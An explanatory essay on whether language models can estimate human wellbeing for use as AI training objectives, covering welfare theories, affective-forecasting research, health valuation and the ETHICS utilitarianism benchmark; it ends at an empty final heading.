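# Can language models estimate human wellbeing well enough to base AI objectives on it?

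## What it means to estimate how good an outcome is for someone

Developers train AI assistants largely on what people ask for and which answers they rate highly. A welfare-based objective would instead be a training goal or decision rule that favours outcomes according to estimates of how good they are for people. Welfare, or wellbeing, here means how good a life or an outcome is for the person who lives it. The estimates could come from a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a passage. A language model will readily give a number for any life described to it, but it is much less clear that the number is accurate enough to guide an AI system.

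Suppose a woman who lives fifteen minutes from her office gets a higher-paid offer from a firm an hour's drive away. She asks an AI assistant to write the acceptance letter and give her some reasons to feel good about the move. An assistant that follows instructions would write both. An assistant that tries to satisfy her preferences might respond differently, because she has twice turned down distant jobs, and a system that infers what she wants from what she does would conclude that she wants her evenings at home. But she could be overestimating or underestimating how good the new job would be for her, so an assistant with a welfare-based objective would encourage her or raise doubts depending on how her life would probably go in each job.

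Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six possible targets for an AI system: a person's instructions, their expressed intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests or wellbeing, and moral values. He argues for looking beyond revealed preferences because people want things that harm them, for instance through ignorance or addiction, and because people with few opportunities come to want less. He also considers wellbeing an incomplete target because it does not determine how to weigh one person's interests against another's.

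There is evidence on the job offer from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey that has asked the same people over many years about their commute and their satisfaction with life. *Stress That Doesn't Pay* (Stutzer and Frey, 2008) followed individuals through 19 years of the survey and found that commuting an hour each way, compared with not commuting, was associated with life satisfaction 0.20 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10. Becoming unemployed was associated with a fall of 0.67. The paper deliberately did not hold pay constant, so the 0.20 is what remains after any higher salary or cheaper housing that came with the longer commute. The loss also appeared among people who had recently changed job or home and so had a chance to choose well.

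We can learn little about one woman from an average like this. *Commuting and Life Satisfaction Revisited*, which also uses German data, finds almost all the harm among people who travel more than 80 kilometres each way. Kühne (2025), in *Take It Easy!*, studied employees whose firms had relocated and found the loss about two and a half times as large for those without flexible hours. Bettig and Lindlacher (2025), in *Involuntary Changes in Commuting Distances*, also used relocations and estimated the average fall in life satisfaction at 3 percent. An estimate good enough to act on would have to account for how far she drives, how flexible her hours are, and probably much else about her.

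Philosophers disagree about what makes an outcome good for someone. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. Desire theorists hold that it goes well when the person actually gets what they want, rather than only believing they have. Many of them count only the desires a person would have if well informed, or desires about the shape of a whole life. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and health, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes all three theories and, as an example of weighing goods, mentions a highly paid job many miles from friends and family. If a woman took such a job, a hedonist would consider how she feels during the drive and in the evenings, and a desire theorist would consider whether this is the career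 she wants. An objective list theorist who counts friendship as a good would count the lost time with friends against the job even if she never misses it.

### Four kinds of utility, and how researchers measure them

Economists and psychologists use the word utility for several different things. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes four of them. *Decision utility* is the weight an outcome has in someone's choices. *Experienced utility* is how good or bad the outcome feels while the person lives through it, *remembered utility* is how good or bad they later judge it to have been, and *predicted utility* is how good or bad they expect it to feel. The paper gives the example of a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters, so their decision utility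 is equal even though the one that shocks him has lower experienced utility.

Healthy people do something similar. In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues review, 32 volunteers held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. The longer trial included all the discomfort of the shorter one, plus some more. When the volunteers could choose which trial to repeat, 69 percent chose the longer. People tend to remember an episode by the average of its most intense moment and its end, and its length has little effect. Among patients having a colonoscopy, the correlation between the length of the procedure and their later rating of it was 0.03.

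Calling such a choice a mistake requires a standard for judging the whole episode. Kahneman and colleagues derive one from three axioms: adding a neutral stretch changes nothing, improving a moment never makes the whole worse, and swapping one part for a better part improves the whole. If u(t) is how pleasant moment t feels, with zero as neutral, then the total utility of an episode is the integral of v(u(t)) over its duration, where v never decreases and equals zero at zero. If the steps of the rating scale are equal in size, v drops out, and total utility is average pleasantness times duration. Suppose the woman would rate the drive −1 on a scale from −3 to +3, and the time at home that it replaces +1. The new job adds an hour and a half of driving a day, so she loses 2 × 1.5 = 3 point-hours each working day, which the new work or the extra money would have to make up.

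Decision utility is the easiest of the four to observe, because researchers can watch what people choose or ask how much they would pay. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists came to treat welfare as satisfied preference partly because pleasure is hard to measure and to compare between people. Experienced utility takes more work to measure. In experience sampling, a beeper or phone prompts people during the day to record how they feel at that moment. The day reconstruction method, which costs less to run, asks people to divide the previous day into episodes and rate their feelings in each from memory. In *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises national statistics offices, recommends a similar diary in which people rate each activity from −3 (very unpleasant) to +3 (very pleasant). Commuting scores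 badly on such measures. In a 2004 study led by Kahneman and cited by Stutzer and Frey, it seemed to bring less positive feeling than any other daily activity. Researchers measure remembered utility by asking people to rate an outcome afterwards, and predicted utility by asking them to rate it beforehand. These predictions contain systematic errors.

The most common measure, the life-satisfaction question, fits none of the four kinds exactly. The OECD's wording is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", with answers from 0 to 10. Close to 90 percent of OECD countries were collecting it by 2023, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025). The question is meant to elicit a considered judgement rather than a passing mood. Stutzer and Frey nevertheless treat the answers as a workable proxy for experienced utility, which is a substantial assumption.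 The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) instead pairs affect, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant a person feels at a given moment, with hedonism, and life satisfaction with desires about one's life as a whole. It adds that high income raises life satisfaction more than it raises affect. The better-paid job could therefore register as a gain in life satisfaction but a loss in affect.

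All of these reports are imperfect measures of wellbeing. People give higher answers by telephone than face to face, and a preceding question about income can affect their answers. The OECD recommends its questions about yesterday's feelings only for surveys of at least 2,000 people, because any one person may have had an unusual day. Even a perfect judge of someone's welfare would therefore predict some of that person's reports incorrectly.

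Statisticians also distrust second-hand answers. The OECD calls it "not appropriate" for one member of a household to answer for another's wellbeing, and a language model's estimate is also second-hand and comes from outside the household. The colonoscopy research is more encouraging. Doctors' ratings of their patients' overall discomfort correlated 0.67 with the patients' own, and for 53 patients an observer's minute-by-minute estimates predicted the later ratings about as well, at 0.71. But these observers were in the room and were judging a single painful procedure, whereas a language model usually has to judge an entire life from a few lines of text.

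### From a language model to a score

The most direct way to get a welfare estimate is to ask a language model for a number. The model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Given a description of the woman's life in the new job, followed by the life-satisfaction question, it might assign 50 percent to "7", 30 percent to "8" and 20 percent to "6". A researcher can take the likeliest answer, 7, or the weighted average, 7.1, which can differ between cases even when the likeliest answer is the same.

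Another way is to describe two outcomes to the model and ask which is better for the person. Many such comparisons can be combined into a scale, usually by assuming that the model picks outcome A over outcome B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are the scores of the two outcomes. If the scores are equal, the model picks each outcome half the time. If A's score is one unit higher, the model picks A 73 percent of the time. The resulting scale has an order and distances but no natural zero, so it can rank the old job above the new one without showing whether either would leave the woman well off.

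Researchers can also train a model to output a score directly. They adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its scores match the satisfaction people reported, or until it gives higher scores to outcomes people judged better than to those they judged worse. If researchers use these scores to train another model, the scoring model is called a reward model.

Reward models are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a standard method for training assistants. Reinforcement learning means learning by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, as Gabriel explains. In RLHF, people say which of two answers they prefer, over many pairs, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The assistant then writes many answers, the reward model scores each one, and the training algorithm changes the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring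 answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the assistant close to its starting point, so training maximises the average of r − βd, where r is the score, d measures how far the assistant has drifted, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

In ordinary RLHF, r predicts how much a rater will like the answer. A welfare-based objective can keep the same training method but use r to estimate how well things go for the user afterwards. Advice to try the drive at rush hour before signing anything might annoy a rater who wanted a letter, but still score high on estimated welfare. These estimates can also guide an assistant without any training. For example, the assistant could draft ten replies, and the system could send the one with the best estimated outcome.

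### Testing the estimates

The basic test is to set the estimates beside what people report about themselves. Five measures cover most of what one needs to know:

- *Mean absolute error* is the average distance between estimate and report, whatever its direction.
- *Correlation* runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely estimates and reports rise and fall together along a straight line.
- *Ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs that the estimates put in the right order; guessing gets half.
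- *Calibration* is agreement between estimates and outcomes: among people given an estimate of 6, the average report should be 6.
- *Spread* is how widely the estimates vary, usually as a standard deviation, compared with how widely the reports vary. Compression means that the estimates vary less.

A model can do perfectly on some of these and badly on others. Take five invented people and an invented model:

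| Person | Reported life satisfaction | Model's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 2 | 7.2 | +5.2 |
| Yusuf | 4 | 7.4 | +3.4 |
| Ingrid | 6 | 7.6 | +1.6 |
| Paul | 8 | 7.8 | −0.2 |
| Dolores | 9 | 7.9 | −1.1 |

The model puts all ten pairs in the right order, and its estimates have a correlation of exactly 1 with the reports. But its mean absolute error is 2.3 points, and guessing the average report, 5.8, for all five people would give a slightly smaller error of 2.24. The model's estimates are too high by 1.78 points on average, and they span only 0.7 points, while the reports span 7. As a result, it rates Marta, who is miserable, as fairly contented.

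With enough real reports, a researcher could correct this model's estimates by subtracting 7 from each and multiplying by ten. Rounding would make that impossible. If the model answered only in whole numbers, Marta and Yusuf would both get 7 and the other three would all get 8, so four of the ten pairs would be tied. The blanket guess of 5.8, by contrast, is perfectly calibrated for this group, because their reports average 5.8, but it cannot tell any of them apart.

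Some compression is appropriate. A forecaster who knows only a person's age and income should stay near the average, because those facts predict little. If well-calibrated estimates correlate 0.5 with the reports, their standard deviation will be half that of the reports. The invented model's correlation is 1, so its estimates should vary as much as the reports do.

### Good enough for which use

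Choosing between two options for one person is the least demanding use of an estimate, because only the order matters and an error that applies equally to both options cancels out. If a model overrates the woman's satisfaction by two points in either job, it can still pick the better job. A test on five different people does not show that a model can do this, because distinguishing a happy person from an unhappy one is a different task from predicting how a change would affect either of them. Stutzer and Frey's estimate for the hour's commute was 0.28 points when they compared different people with similar characteristics, and 0.20 when they followed the same people over time. They trust the smaller figure more, because people with long commutes may differ from others in ways the survey does not record. A language model that has learned only how different people compare could misjudge the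 effect of changing one person's circumstances.

Measuring gains is harder because the size of a difference matters. If Yusuf's satisfaction rose from 4 to 6, the invented model would estimate a gain of only 0.2 points, and someone relying on it might conclude that the change wasn't worth its cost. The same error would weaken training. Adding a constant to every r leaves the best policy in RLHF unchanged, but shrinking every r to a tenth has the same effect on that policy as multiplying the penalty β by ten, so the assistant would learn much less from the differences that remain.

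Comparing people's wellbeing, for instance to decide who most needs help, requires a common scale on which one person's 4 means roughly the same as another's. Economists have long doubted that people's ratings are comparable in this way. Stutzer and Frey think the problem is smaller in practice than in theory, partly because when people call themselves happy, their friends and relatives tend to agree.

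For each of these uses, the estimate also needs a baseline to beat. The easiest to beat is the group average, and a simple statistical formula given the same facts is harder. Where the aim is to replace approval as a training signal, the baseline is the approval rating itself. For the job offer, it is the woman's own forecast. She knows far more about herself than any model could learn from a short description, though she has probably never lived with a commute that long. The effect she has to predict is also small. Stutzer and Frey estimate that going from a fifteen-minute commute to an hour-long one lowers life satisfaction by about 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

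## How well people predict their own happiness

Psychologists call the prediction of one's own or another person's future feelings affective forecasting. The woman with the job offer does this when she imagines the drive, and a model would have to beat her forecast. Language models also learn from forecasts like hers. People write about jobs, weddings, illness and divorce mostly while they are anticipating or going through them, and less often years later, when there is little left to report. If their forecasts contain systematic errors, their writing probably does too.

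### Life satisfaction after major events

In 1971 the psychologists Brickman and Campbell proposed that people get used to nearly everything and return to a personal baseline of happiness, a process researchers call adaptation. Much of the early evidence compared different people at a single moment, such as paraplegics and people without that injury, so it didn't show how happy each group had been before. Panel surveys avoid this problem by following the same people over time. According to *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, a series of such studies in the 2000s challenged the assumption that people can adapt to any circumstances.

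*Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) used twenty years of the German panel to estimate the effect of each life event in every year after it happened. Men who lost their jobs and stayed unemployed were 0.76 points less satisfied in the first year, on a scale from 0 to 10, and 0.85 points less satisfied in the fifth. For women the loss was 0.53 points in the first year and shrank only after about four years, by which time very few women remained in the data. Widowhood had the largest initial effect, a loss of 1.02 points for both sexes. The loss fell to 0.21 for men and 0.32 for women in the second year, then disappeared. Marriage initially raised satisfaction by 0.31 points for men and 0.39 for women, but the gain had disappeared by the third year.

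These effects are small compared with the differences between people. The men's ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.8, so even the death of a spouse lowered the average by little more than half a standard deviation. Satisfaction also tended to change before the event. Women whose husbands would die within the year were already 0.53 points below their usual level, perhaps because many of the husbands were ill. Comparing satisfaction after a death with satisfaction in the months just before it would therefore understate the drop.

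Estimates of how far people adapt to unemployment depend on whom a study follows. Clark and colleagues estimated the effect on people who were still out of work. Odermatt and Stutzer (2017), in *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, followed everyone who lost a job, including those who soon found another, and the average loss in wellbeing fell from 0.82 points in the first year to 0.16 after five. An adviser would need Odermatt and Stutzer's estimate for someone who has just become unemployed and Clark and colleagues' estimate for someone who will stay unemployed. For disability, which they defined as a legally certified loss of at least 30 percent of earning capacity, Odermatt and Stutzer found a loss in wellbeing of 0.65 points at first and 0.29 after five years. That fits the judgement of Diener and colleagues, quoted in *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being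 reducing?*, that people do not fully adapt to severe disability even after many years.

Studies conflict on whether wellbeing recovers after widowhood. *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) pooled 188 publications covering 65,911 people. According to *Repeated Bereavement Takes Its Toll on Subjective Well-Being*, it found that wellbeing stayed lower after widowhood, divorce and unemployment, while the gains from marriage and childbirth faded. In the German studies, widowed people returned to their old level within about three years. A model that predicts full recovery from bereavement could therefore match the German studies but not the pooled results.

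The most useful study of changes in income is an Australian one, *The differential impact of major life events on cognitive and affective wellbeing* (Kettlewell, Morris and colleagues, 2020). It estimated the effects of 18 kinds of event while holding the others constant, to separate the effect of a divorce, for example, from that of the house move that came with it. It measured both life satisfaction and affect, using nine questions about mood and energy for affect. A major financial loss, such as bankruptcy, lowered both, and people did not adapt to it. A major gain, such as an inheritance or a lottery win, raised life satisfaction lastingly, but affect returned to its earlier level within two years. Ordinary income seems to matter less. In Clark and colleagues' unemployment regressions, an extra thousand a month in household income was associated with a gain of about 0.02 points at most,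 but those regressions held employment and health constant, so they left out any effect income has through them.

### Forecasts beside outcomes

Between 1991 and 2004, the German survey asked people about their life satisfaction and then asked, "And how do you think you will feel in five years?" Odermatt and Stutzer compared people's answers to the second question in their first interview after a major event with the same panel's life satisfaction five years later. They measured both against each person's own level more than three years before the event, which removes the effect of habitual optimism or pessimism. They also adjusted for age, because young people in this survey overestimate their future life satisfaction and old people underestimate it.

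| Event | Actual change, first year | Forecast for five years later | Actual change, five years later | Forecast error | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widowhood | −1.24 | −0.62 | +0.02 | −0.63 | 0.50 |
| Unemployment | −0.82 | −0.38 | −0.16 | −0.21 | 0.33 |
| Disability | −0.65 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.20 | 0.56 |
| Marriage | +0.35 | +0.20 | +0.07 | +0.13 | 0.48 |
| Separation | −0.60 | +0.05 | 0.00 | +0.05 | – |

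People correctly predicted the direction in which their happiness would change but underestimated the size of the change. The newly widowed expected to feel better in five years than they did at the time, and the newly married expected to lose some of their initial happiness. Widowed people were already better off in the second year (−0.48) than they had forecast for the fifth (−0.62).

The last column gives the size of the mistake as a share of the adjustment that was still to come. Odermatt and Stutzer treat a forecast P as a mixture of how satisfied the person will really be, L, and how satisfied they are now, N:

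P = (1 − α)L + αN, so α = (P − L) / (N − L).

If α is 0, the forecast is correct, and if α is 1, the person expects to feel in five years exactly as they feel today. For widowhood, α is (−0.617 − 0.017) / (−1.241 − 0.017), or 0.50, so people foresaw half of their recovery.

The prediction errors for widowhood and unemployment are well established. The errors for disability and marriage are significant only at the 10 percent level, and the marriage error is about a third as large among people who gave both a forecast and a later report. People who separated from a partner predicted correctly on average, and the error for divorce was not significant either.

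A forecast can also be wrong because circumstances change unexpectedly. A widow might correctly predict how she would feel alone but not expect to find a new partner. To separate these errors, Odermatt and Stutzer looked at people who were still widowed five years later. Their forecasts were too low by the same 0.63 points, which finding a new partner can't explain. People who remained disabled were too pessimistic by 0.32 points. The long-term unemployed were, if anything, slightly too optimistic, although there were few of them. They also hadn't adapted to unemployment, so a failure to foresee adaptation couldn't have biased their forecasts.

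The data give little support to other possible explanations. The error was larger, at −0.49, among 358 people whose workplace had closed, so it probably doesn't arise just because gloomy people are more likely to lose their jobs. Odermatt and Stutzer used a question about the previous year's satisfaction to check whether widowed or unemployed people had changed how they used the scale, so that a 7 meant less to them than it used to, and found no sign that they had. People who had separated accurately forecast a rise of 0.64 points from their current level, so they weren't simply repeating the number they had just given for their present satisfaction.

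### Why the forecasts go wrong

Impact bias is the tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings. In a well-known 1998 study, Gilbert and colleagues asked people to imagine being denied tenure, a permanent university post, and to rate how happy they would be some time afterwards. People expected the refusal to hurt more than it did. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022) reviews many such results, including one with kidney patients. Before a transplant, the patients expected their quality of life a year later to be about 25 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100, but afterwards they reported an improvement of 15 points.

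Comparing options can by itself cause people to mispredict their happiness. In 2003, Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert studied undergraduates whose university was about to assign them at random to a dormitory for the next three years. The dormitories differed considerably in their physical features but little in their social life. Students predicted that the physical features would affect their happiness more, even though they recognised, when asked directly, that social life was more important. Setting options side by side draws attention to whatever differs between them. This is a problem for any welfare scale built from pairwise comparisons, because every comparison can lead to the same mistake.

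The *focusing illusion* is the more general tendency to overrate the importance of whatever one is thinking about. Schkade and Kahneman asked people in California and the American Midwest how satisfied they were with their lives, on a scale from −5 to +5, and how satisfied they thought people in each region would be. Both groups rated their own lives at about 2.8, but predicted that Californians would be about 0.6 points more satisfied than Midwesterners. Californians did like their weather better, as both groups expected, but this made no visible difference to their overall satisfaction. The woman with the job offer could overestimate how happy the job would make her if she is thinking about the salary, or underestimate it if she is thinking about the motorway.

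People also underrate their own ability to cope. Psychologists call this immune neglect, after the idea of a "psychological immune system" that helps people make sense of bad events. A 2009 study cited by the Happier Lives Institute compared patients who had reversible bowel surgery with patients whose surgery was permanent. The permanent group was more satisfied with their lives. One explanation is that people come to terms with a condition once they know it will not change. The groups were not randomly assigned, so other differences between them might explain part of the result. The data on still-widowed Germans are stronger evidence that people fail to foresee adaptation, but they do not show whether people adapted by actively coping or merely by thinking about the loss less often.

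*Projection bias* is the tendency to assume that one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. It would make α in the formula above larger than zero, and the German estimates of α, between a third and a little over a half, are one measure of how large the bias might be. In one respect they are an upper bound, because α also picks up unexpected changes in circumstances. Projection bias can make forecasts too low as well as too high. *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings* (Lench, Levine and colleagues, 2019) mentions experiments in which people underestimated their reactions to things with strong sensory appeal, such as the smell of baking cookies, which was absent when they made the forecast.

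Experience may not correct these errors, because people learn from what they remember, and memory takes little account of how long an episode lasted, as the cold-water experiment showed. By the previous section's measure of total utility, ten hours of discomfort at −1 are worse than two hours at −3 (−10 against −6), but someone who judges by the peak will think the two hours worse. The Happier Lives Institute suspects that people underrate chronic conditions for this reason, and points to evidence that people in chronic pain are less satisfied with their lives than people with severe physical impairments. People can also misremember their earlier wellbeing. After their operations, the kidney patients remembered their previous quality of life as much worse than they had rated it at the time, which would make the improvement from the transplant seem closer to what they had hoped for.

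### How much of the error is in the question

In 2012 Levine and three colleagues argued that the way researchers asked their questions had inflated the impact bias. A typical study asks people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" a year later. When the time comes, the researchers ask how happy people are these days, without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues found that most participants thought the first question was about how they would feel when thinking about the event. If so, the forecast and the later report describe different things, and the forecast will almost always look exaggerated. In their literature review, the average overestimate was 0.55 standard deviations, but it appeared reliably only when researchers had used the "general" question and left a delay after the event.

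Wilson and Gilbert, two of the psychologists who had established the bias, disputed this in 2013. The German survey at least partly supports them, because its question about the next five years names no event, yet the forecasts still missed by as much as 0.63 points. An earlier question could have reminded people of the event. In five of the years, the survey asked about changes in the family just before the satisfaction questions. Odermatt and Stutzer used this to test whether such a reminder altered the forecasts and found no statistically significant effect.

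Lench and colleagues, who include Levine, then ran two field studies that asked the questions separately. In the first, 643 students in California and Texas predicted two weeks before an exam how they would feel two days after learning their grade. They rated how intensely they would feel about the grade, how often they would feel that way, and how much it would affect their overall mood, and later answered the same questions about how they had felt. In the second, 706 Americans made predictions three weeks before the 2016 presidential election, and reported their feelings in the week of the result and again three weeks later. The researchers excluded people who thought either candidate's victory would be bad. The analysis covers happiness among those who welcomed Donald Trump's win, and anger and fear among those who did not.

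| Average overestimate, in scale points | Exam grade | Election |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity of feeling about the event | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Frequency of that feeling | 1.16 | 1.37 |
| Effect on overall mood | 0.55 | 1.25 |
| Standard "in general" question | 2.02 | 1.62 |

People forecast the intensity of their feelings best, and for the election their average error was close to zero. They were worse at forecasting how often they would have those feelings, apparently because they expected to think about the event more than they did. The students who most overestimated how often they would think about the grade also tended to most overestimate how often they would feel happy or unhappy about it. People overestimated the election's effect on their mood by 0.84 points in the first week and by 1.76 points three weeks later, as one would expect if they had not foreseen that they would adapt.

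The rows are not strictly comparable, because the election study used nine-point scales for intensity and eleven-point scales for frequency and mood, but the gap is too wide for the scales to explain. In the exam study, people predicted intensity only very slightly more accurately than mood, and the difference was barely significant. The average error can also be near zero when individual errors are large, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Individual errors in predicting the intensity of feeling after the election had a standard deviation of 1.78 points, so many people's predictions must have been much too high or too low.

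Levine's criticism holds up best for the exam, where the standard question produced an overestimate nearly four times as large as the explicit question about mood did. For the election the difference was much smaller. Wording therefore accounts for some of the impact bias in the classic studies, but people still overestimate how much of the time an event will affect their mood. This is the more serious error for estimating welfare, because total utility depends on how someone feels throughout the day, including the many hours when they aren't thinking about the event.

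People also sometimes underestimate how good something will make them feel. Yang, Conner and Sheeran (2025), in *Foreseeing versus feeling*, asked 857 people how they expected eight health behaviours to make them feel, and three months later asked how the behaviours had felt. On the whole, the behaviours felt better than people had expected. People whose forecasts were accurate also did more of the behaviours, even after the researchers accounted for habits and intentions. The study did not manipulate anyone's forecast, so it cannot show that correcting one would change behaviour. Lench and colleagues cite a similar result for conversations with strangers, which people enjoy more than they expect to. Correcting all forecasts for exaggeration would make estimates in these cases worse, because it would lower forecasts that are already too low.

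### Imagined illness and lived illness

Health economists have built forecasts of this kind into public decisions. To compare treatments for different diseases, they use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which multiplies the time a person lives by the value of their state of health. The value is 1 for full health and 0 for a state as bad as being dead. These values usually come from members of the public who imagine being ill. In *Valuing health-related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2017), 996 randomly chosen adults in England valued such states. Each state specified one of five levels of severity for problems with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression.

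The main task was a *time trade-off*, in which the interviewer asks someone to imagine living in a given state for ten years and then dying, and finds the number of healthy years, t, that the person considers just as good. The value of the state is t/10, so someone who considers five healthy years as good as ten years with severe pain values that state at 0.5. If the person would rather die at once than live in the state, both options get ten healthy years added at the start, which lets the value fall as low as −1. From these answers and a set of simpler choices between states, Devlin and colleagues calculated values for all 3,125 combinations, ranging from −0.285 to 0.950. They rated 5.1 percent of the states worse than death. An earlier British set of values, for a version of the questionnaire with three levels instead of five, rated about a third of its states worse than death, with a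 minimum of −0.594. The values therefore depend heavily on how researchers describe the states and model the answers.

Healthy people often underestimate how happy people with an illness are. In a 2005 study by Riis and colleagues, which the Happier Lives Institute reviews, dialysis patients and healthy people rated their mood on a scale from −2 to +2. The patients averaged 0.7 and the healthy people 0.8. The healthy people guessed that their own mood would be −0.4 if they were on dialysis, while the patients overestimated how good their mood would be if they were healthy, guessing 1.2. In another study, healthy people expected those with a chronic condition such as diabetes, asthma or epilepsy to rate their happiness at 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 9. People with such conditions actually averaged 5.9, compared with 6.3 for the healthy people.

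The Happier Lives Institute concludes that researchers should ask patients how they feel instead of relying on the public's guesses. The case for asking the public, as Devlin and colleagues give it, is that taxpayers and potential patients should have a say in how a health service spends its money. This argument is about who should decide, so it would hold even if the public's forecasts were poor. Patients' moods also may not be the right replacement. Mood measures experienced utility, while the time trade-off measures what people would give up, which is closer to decision utility. The dialysis patients' mood was nearly as good as healthy people's, so a health service that counted only average mood would have little reason to pay for a cure, even though the patients thought they would be happier without the disease.

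The public's errors also vary by condition. The Happier Lives Institute argues that people especially underestimate how bad mental illness is, because it is hard to imagine and, unlike many physical disabilities, is hard for the person who has it to ignore. In one study it cites, respondents expected people to adapt more readily to depression than to paraplegia, when the reverse is true. Yet the English public gave pain and anxiety or depression the greatest weight of the five dimensions. People may take mental illness seriously when asked about it in a questionnaire and still misjudge how long the suffering will last.

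### What a model trained on this text should get wrong

A language model's training text contains forecasts, accounts written in the thick of events, and memories with the distortions that memory brings. It also contains the research on all of these, along with popular books and textbooks that present the impact bias as settled. The model could therefore repeat the ordinary human errors or overcorrect for them. Both possibilities lead to predictions that researchers can test against people's reports:

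1. Given a description of someone whose spouse has just died, a model will put their life satisfaction in five years below its earlier level. The newly widowed Germans forecast a shortfall of 0.62 points, and on average there was none. An estimate near 0.62 would suggest that the model has learned the forecast instead of the outcome.
2. If the model has instead absorbed the lesson that people get used to everything, it will predict recovery for a man who stays unemployed for five years. In the German data such men were still at least half a point less satisfied.
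3. Adding one vivid fact to an otherwise identical profile, such as a move to California, will change the estimate by more than the fact changes people's reports. This could happen even if the model's estimates vary too little from person to person, because differences between people depend on a great many facts that no one has mentioned.
4. A model will give nearly the same answer when asked how someone will feel about an event and how they will feel in general some weeks later. The second answer should be much closer to the person's usual level.
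5. Estimates of patients' mood will fall nearer to healthy people's guesses than to what patients report. For dialysis, that means nearer to −0.4 than to 0.7.
6. Doubling the length of an unpleasant episode will hardly alter the estimated harm, and adding a milder stretch at the end will reduce it.
7. Models will underestimate how good people feel after exercising or doing other things for their health, and how much they enjoy talking to strangers.

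The published averages are a poor test of a model because they may be in its training data. A model trained on the German widowhood figures could give the correct answer for widowhood and still misjudge an event that no panel study has covered. A fair test needs survey answers collected after the model's training ended, or at least individual records that were never public. It also needs the respondents' own forecasts, since a model that makes all the same kinds of errors as they do could still forecast better if its errors are smaller.

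## Learning a utility function from ranked scenarios

The earliest direct attempts to train a model of welfare used comparisons of imagined events rather than self-reports. Researchers asked paid online workers which of two events would be more pleasant, and trained language models to reproduce the answers. *Aligning AI with Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) did this as part of ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 short examples for testing whether a model can predict common moral judgments. One of its five parts is named after utilitarianism, the theory that we should make everyone's life go as well as possible. That part contains about 23,000 pairs of scenarios, ranked only by pleasantness because pleasure and pain have an especially strong influence on wellbeing.

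Workers wrote short scenarios and ranked them from most to least pleasant for the person in them. They were told to take the view of a typical person from the United States. In one pair, someone eats something that looks sweet but tastes sour, either an apple or a capsule of laundry detergent. In another, someone learns that they have cancer, either on their birthday or on their wedding day. Seven other workers then judged each comparison, and a set of scenarios was kept only if a majority agreed with the original order on every comparison in it.

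### From rankings to scores

The model reads one scenario s at a time and gives it a single number, U(s). If people ranked s1 above s2, training tries to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(U(s1) − U(s2)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

As before, σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. Suppose the model starts by giving the sour apple 0.2 and the detergent 1.0. The gap is −0.8, so the model gives people's ranking a probability of only 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. The slope of the loss determines how strongly training adjusts each score. Here its size is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69 for both scores, and training raises the apple's score and lowers the detergent's. If one step moved each score by that amount, the apple would have 0.89 and the detergent 0.31. The scores would then match people's ranking, with a probability of 0.64 and a loss of 0.44. The adjustment shrinks as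 the apple's score rises further above the detergent's, and at a gap of 3 it is only 0.05.

The algorithm adjusts the scores only indirectly, by changing the model's parameters, and this also changes the scores of similar scenarios. As a result, the model can score scenarios that no worker has ranked.

Hendrycks and colleagues trained several language models of the time in this way. They also tested GPT-3, a much larger model, without training it on the pairs. Instead, they showed it a few example ratings and asked it to rate each activity from 1 to 10. For every model, they counted how often the scenario that people preferred got the higher score. They also built a hard test from the examples that two small models had got most badly wrong. This removes many pairs that a model could solve from superficial cues, and it can push a weak model's accuracy below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

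| Model | Ordinary test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word meanings, ignoring order | 67.9% | 42.6% |
| GPT-3, rating from 1 to 10 | 73.7% | 64.8% |
| BERT-large | 74.6% | 49.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.5% | 62.9% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 81.9% | 67.4% |

The figures for the trained models are the best of several runs, so they slightly overstate typical performance. GPT-3 came close to the best trained model on the hard test without access to the rankings.

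Some of RoBERTa-large's scores look sensible. A mother's promise of $10 scored 6.3 if the money was coming today, 6.0 for tomorrow and 4.8 for next month. Other scores cannot be right. Winning $100,000 scored 15.2, but winning $101,000 scored 14.9 and winning $101,101 only 11.5. A half-full cup scored 0.2 and a half-empty one −1.7. The death of everyone on Earth scored higher than a severe car accident. Saving a thousand lives scored 8.8 and saving a million 9.3. That small gap is absurd as a measure of the good done, but defensible as a measure of how the rescuer feels, which is what the workers were ranking. A model can make such errors and still have high accuracy if few test pairs expose them, but a system searching for high-scoring outcomes might well find them.

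### How later models do

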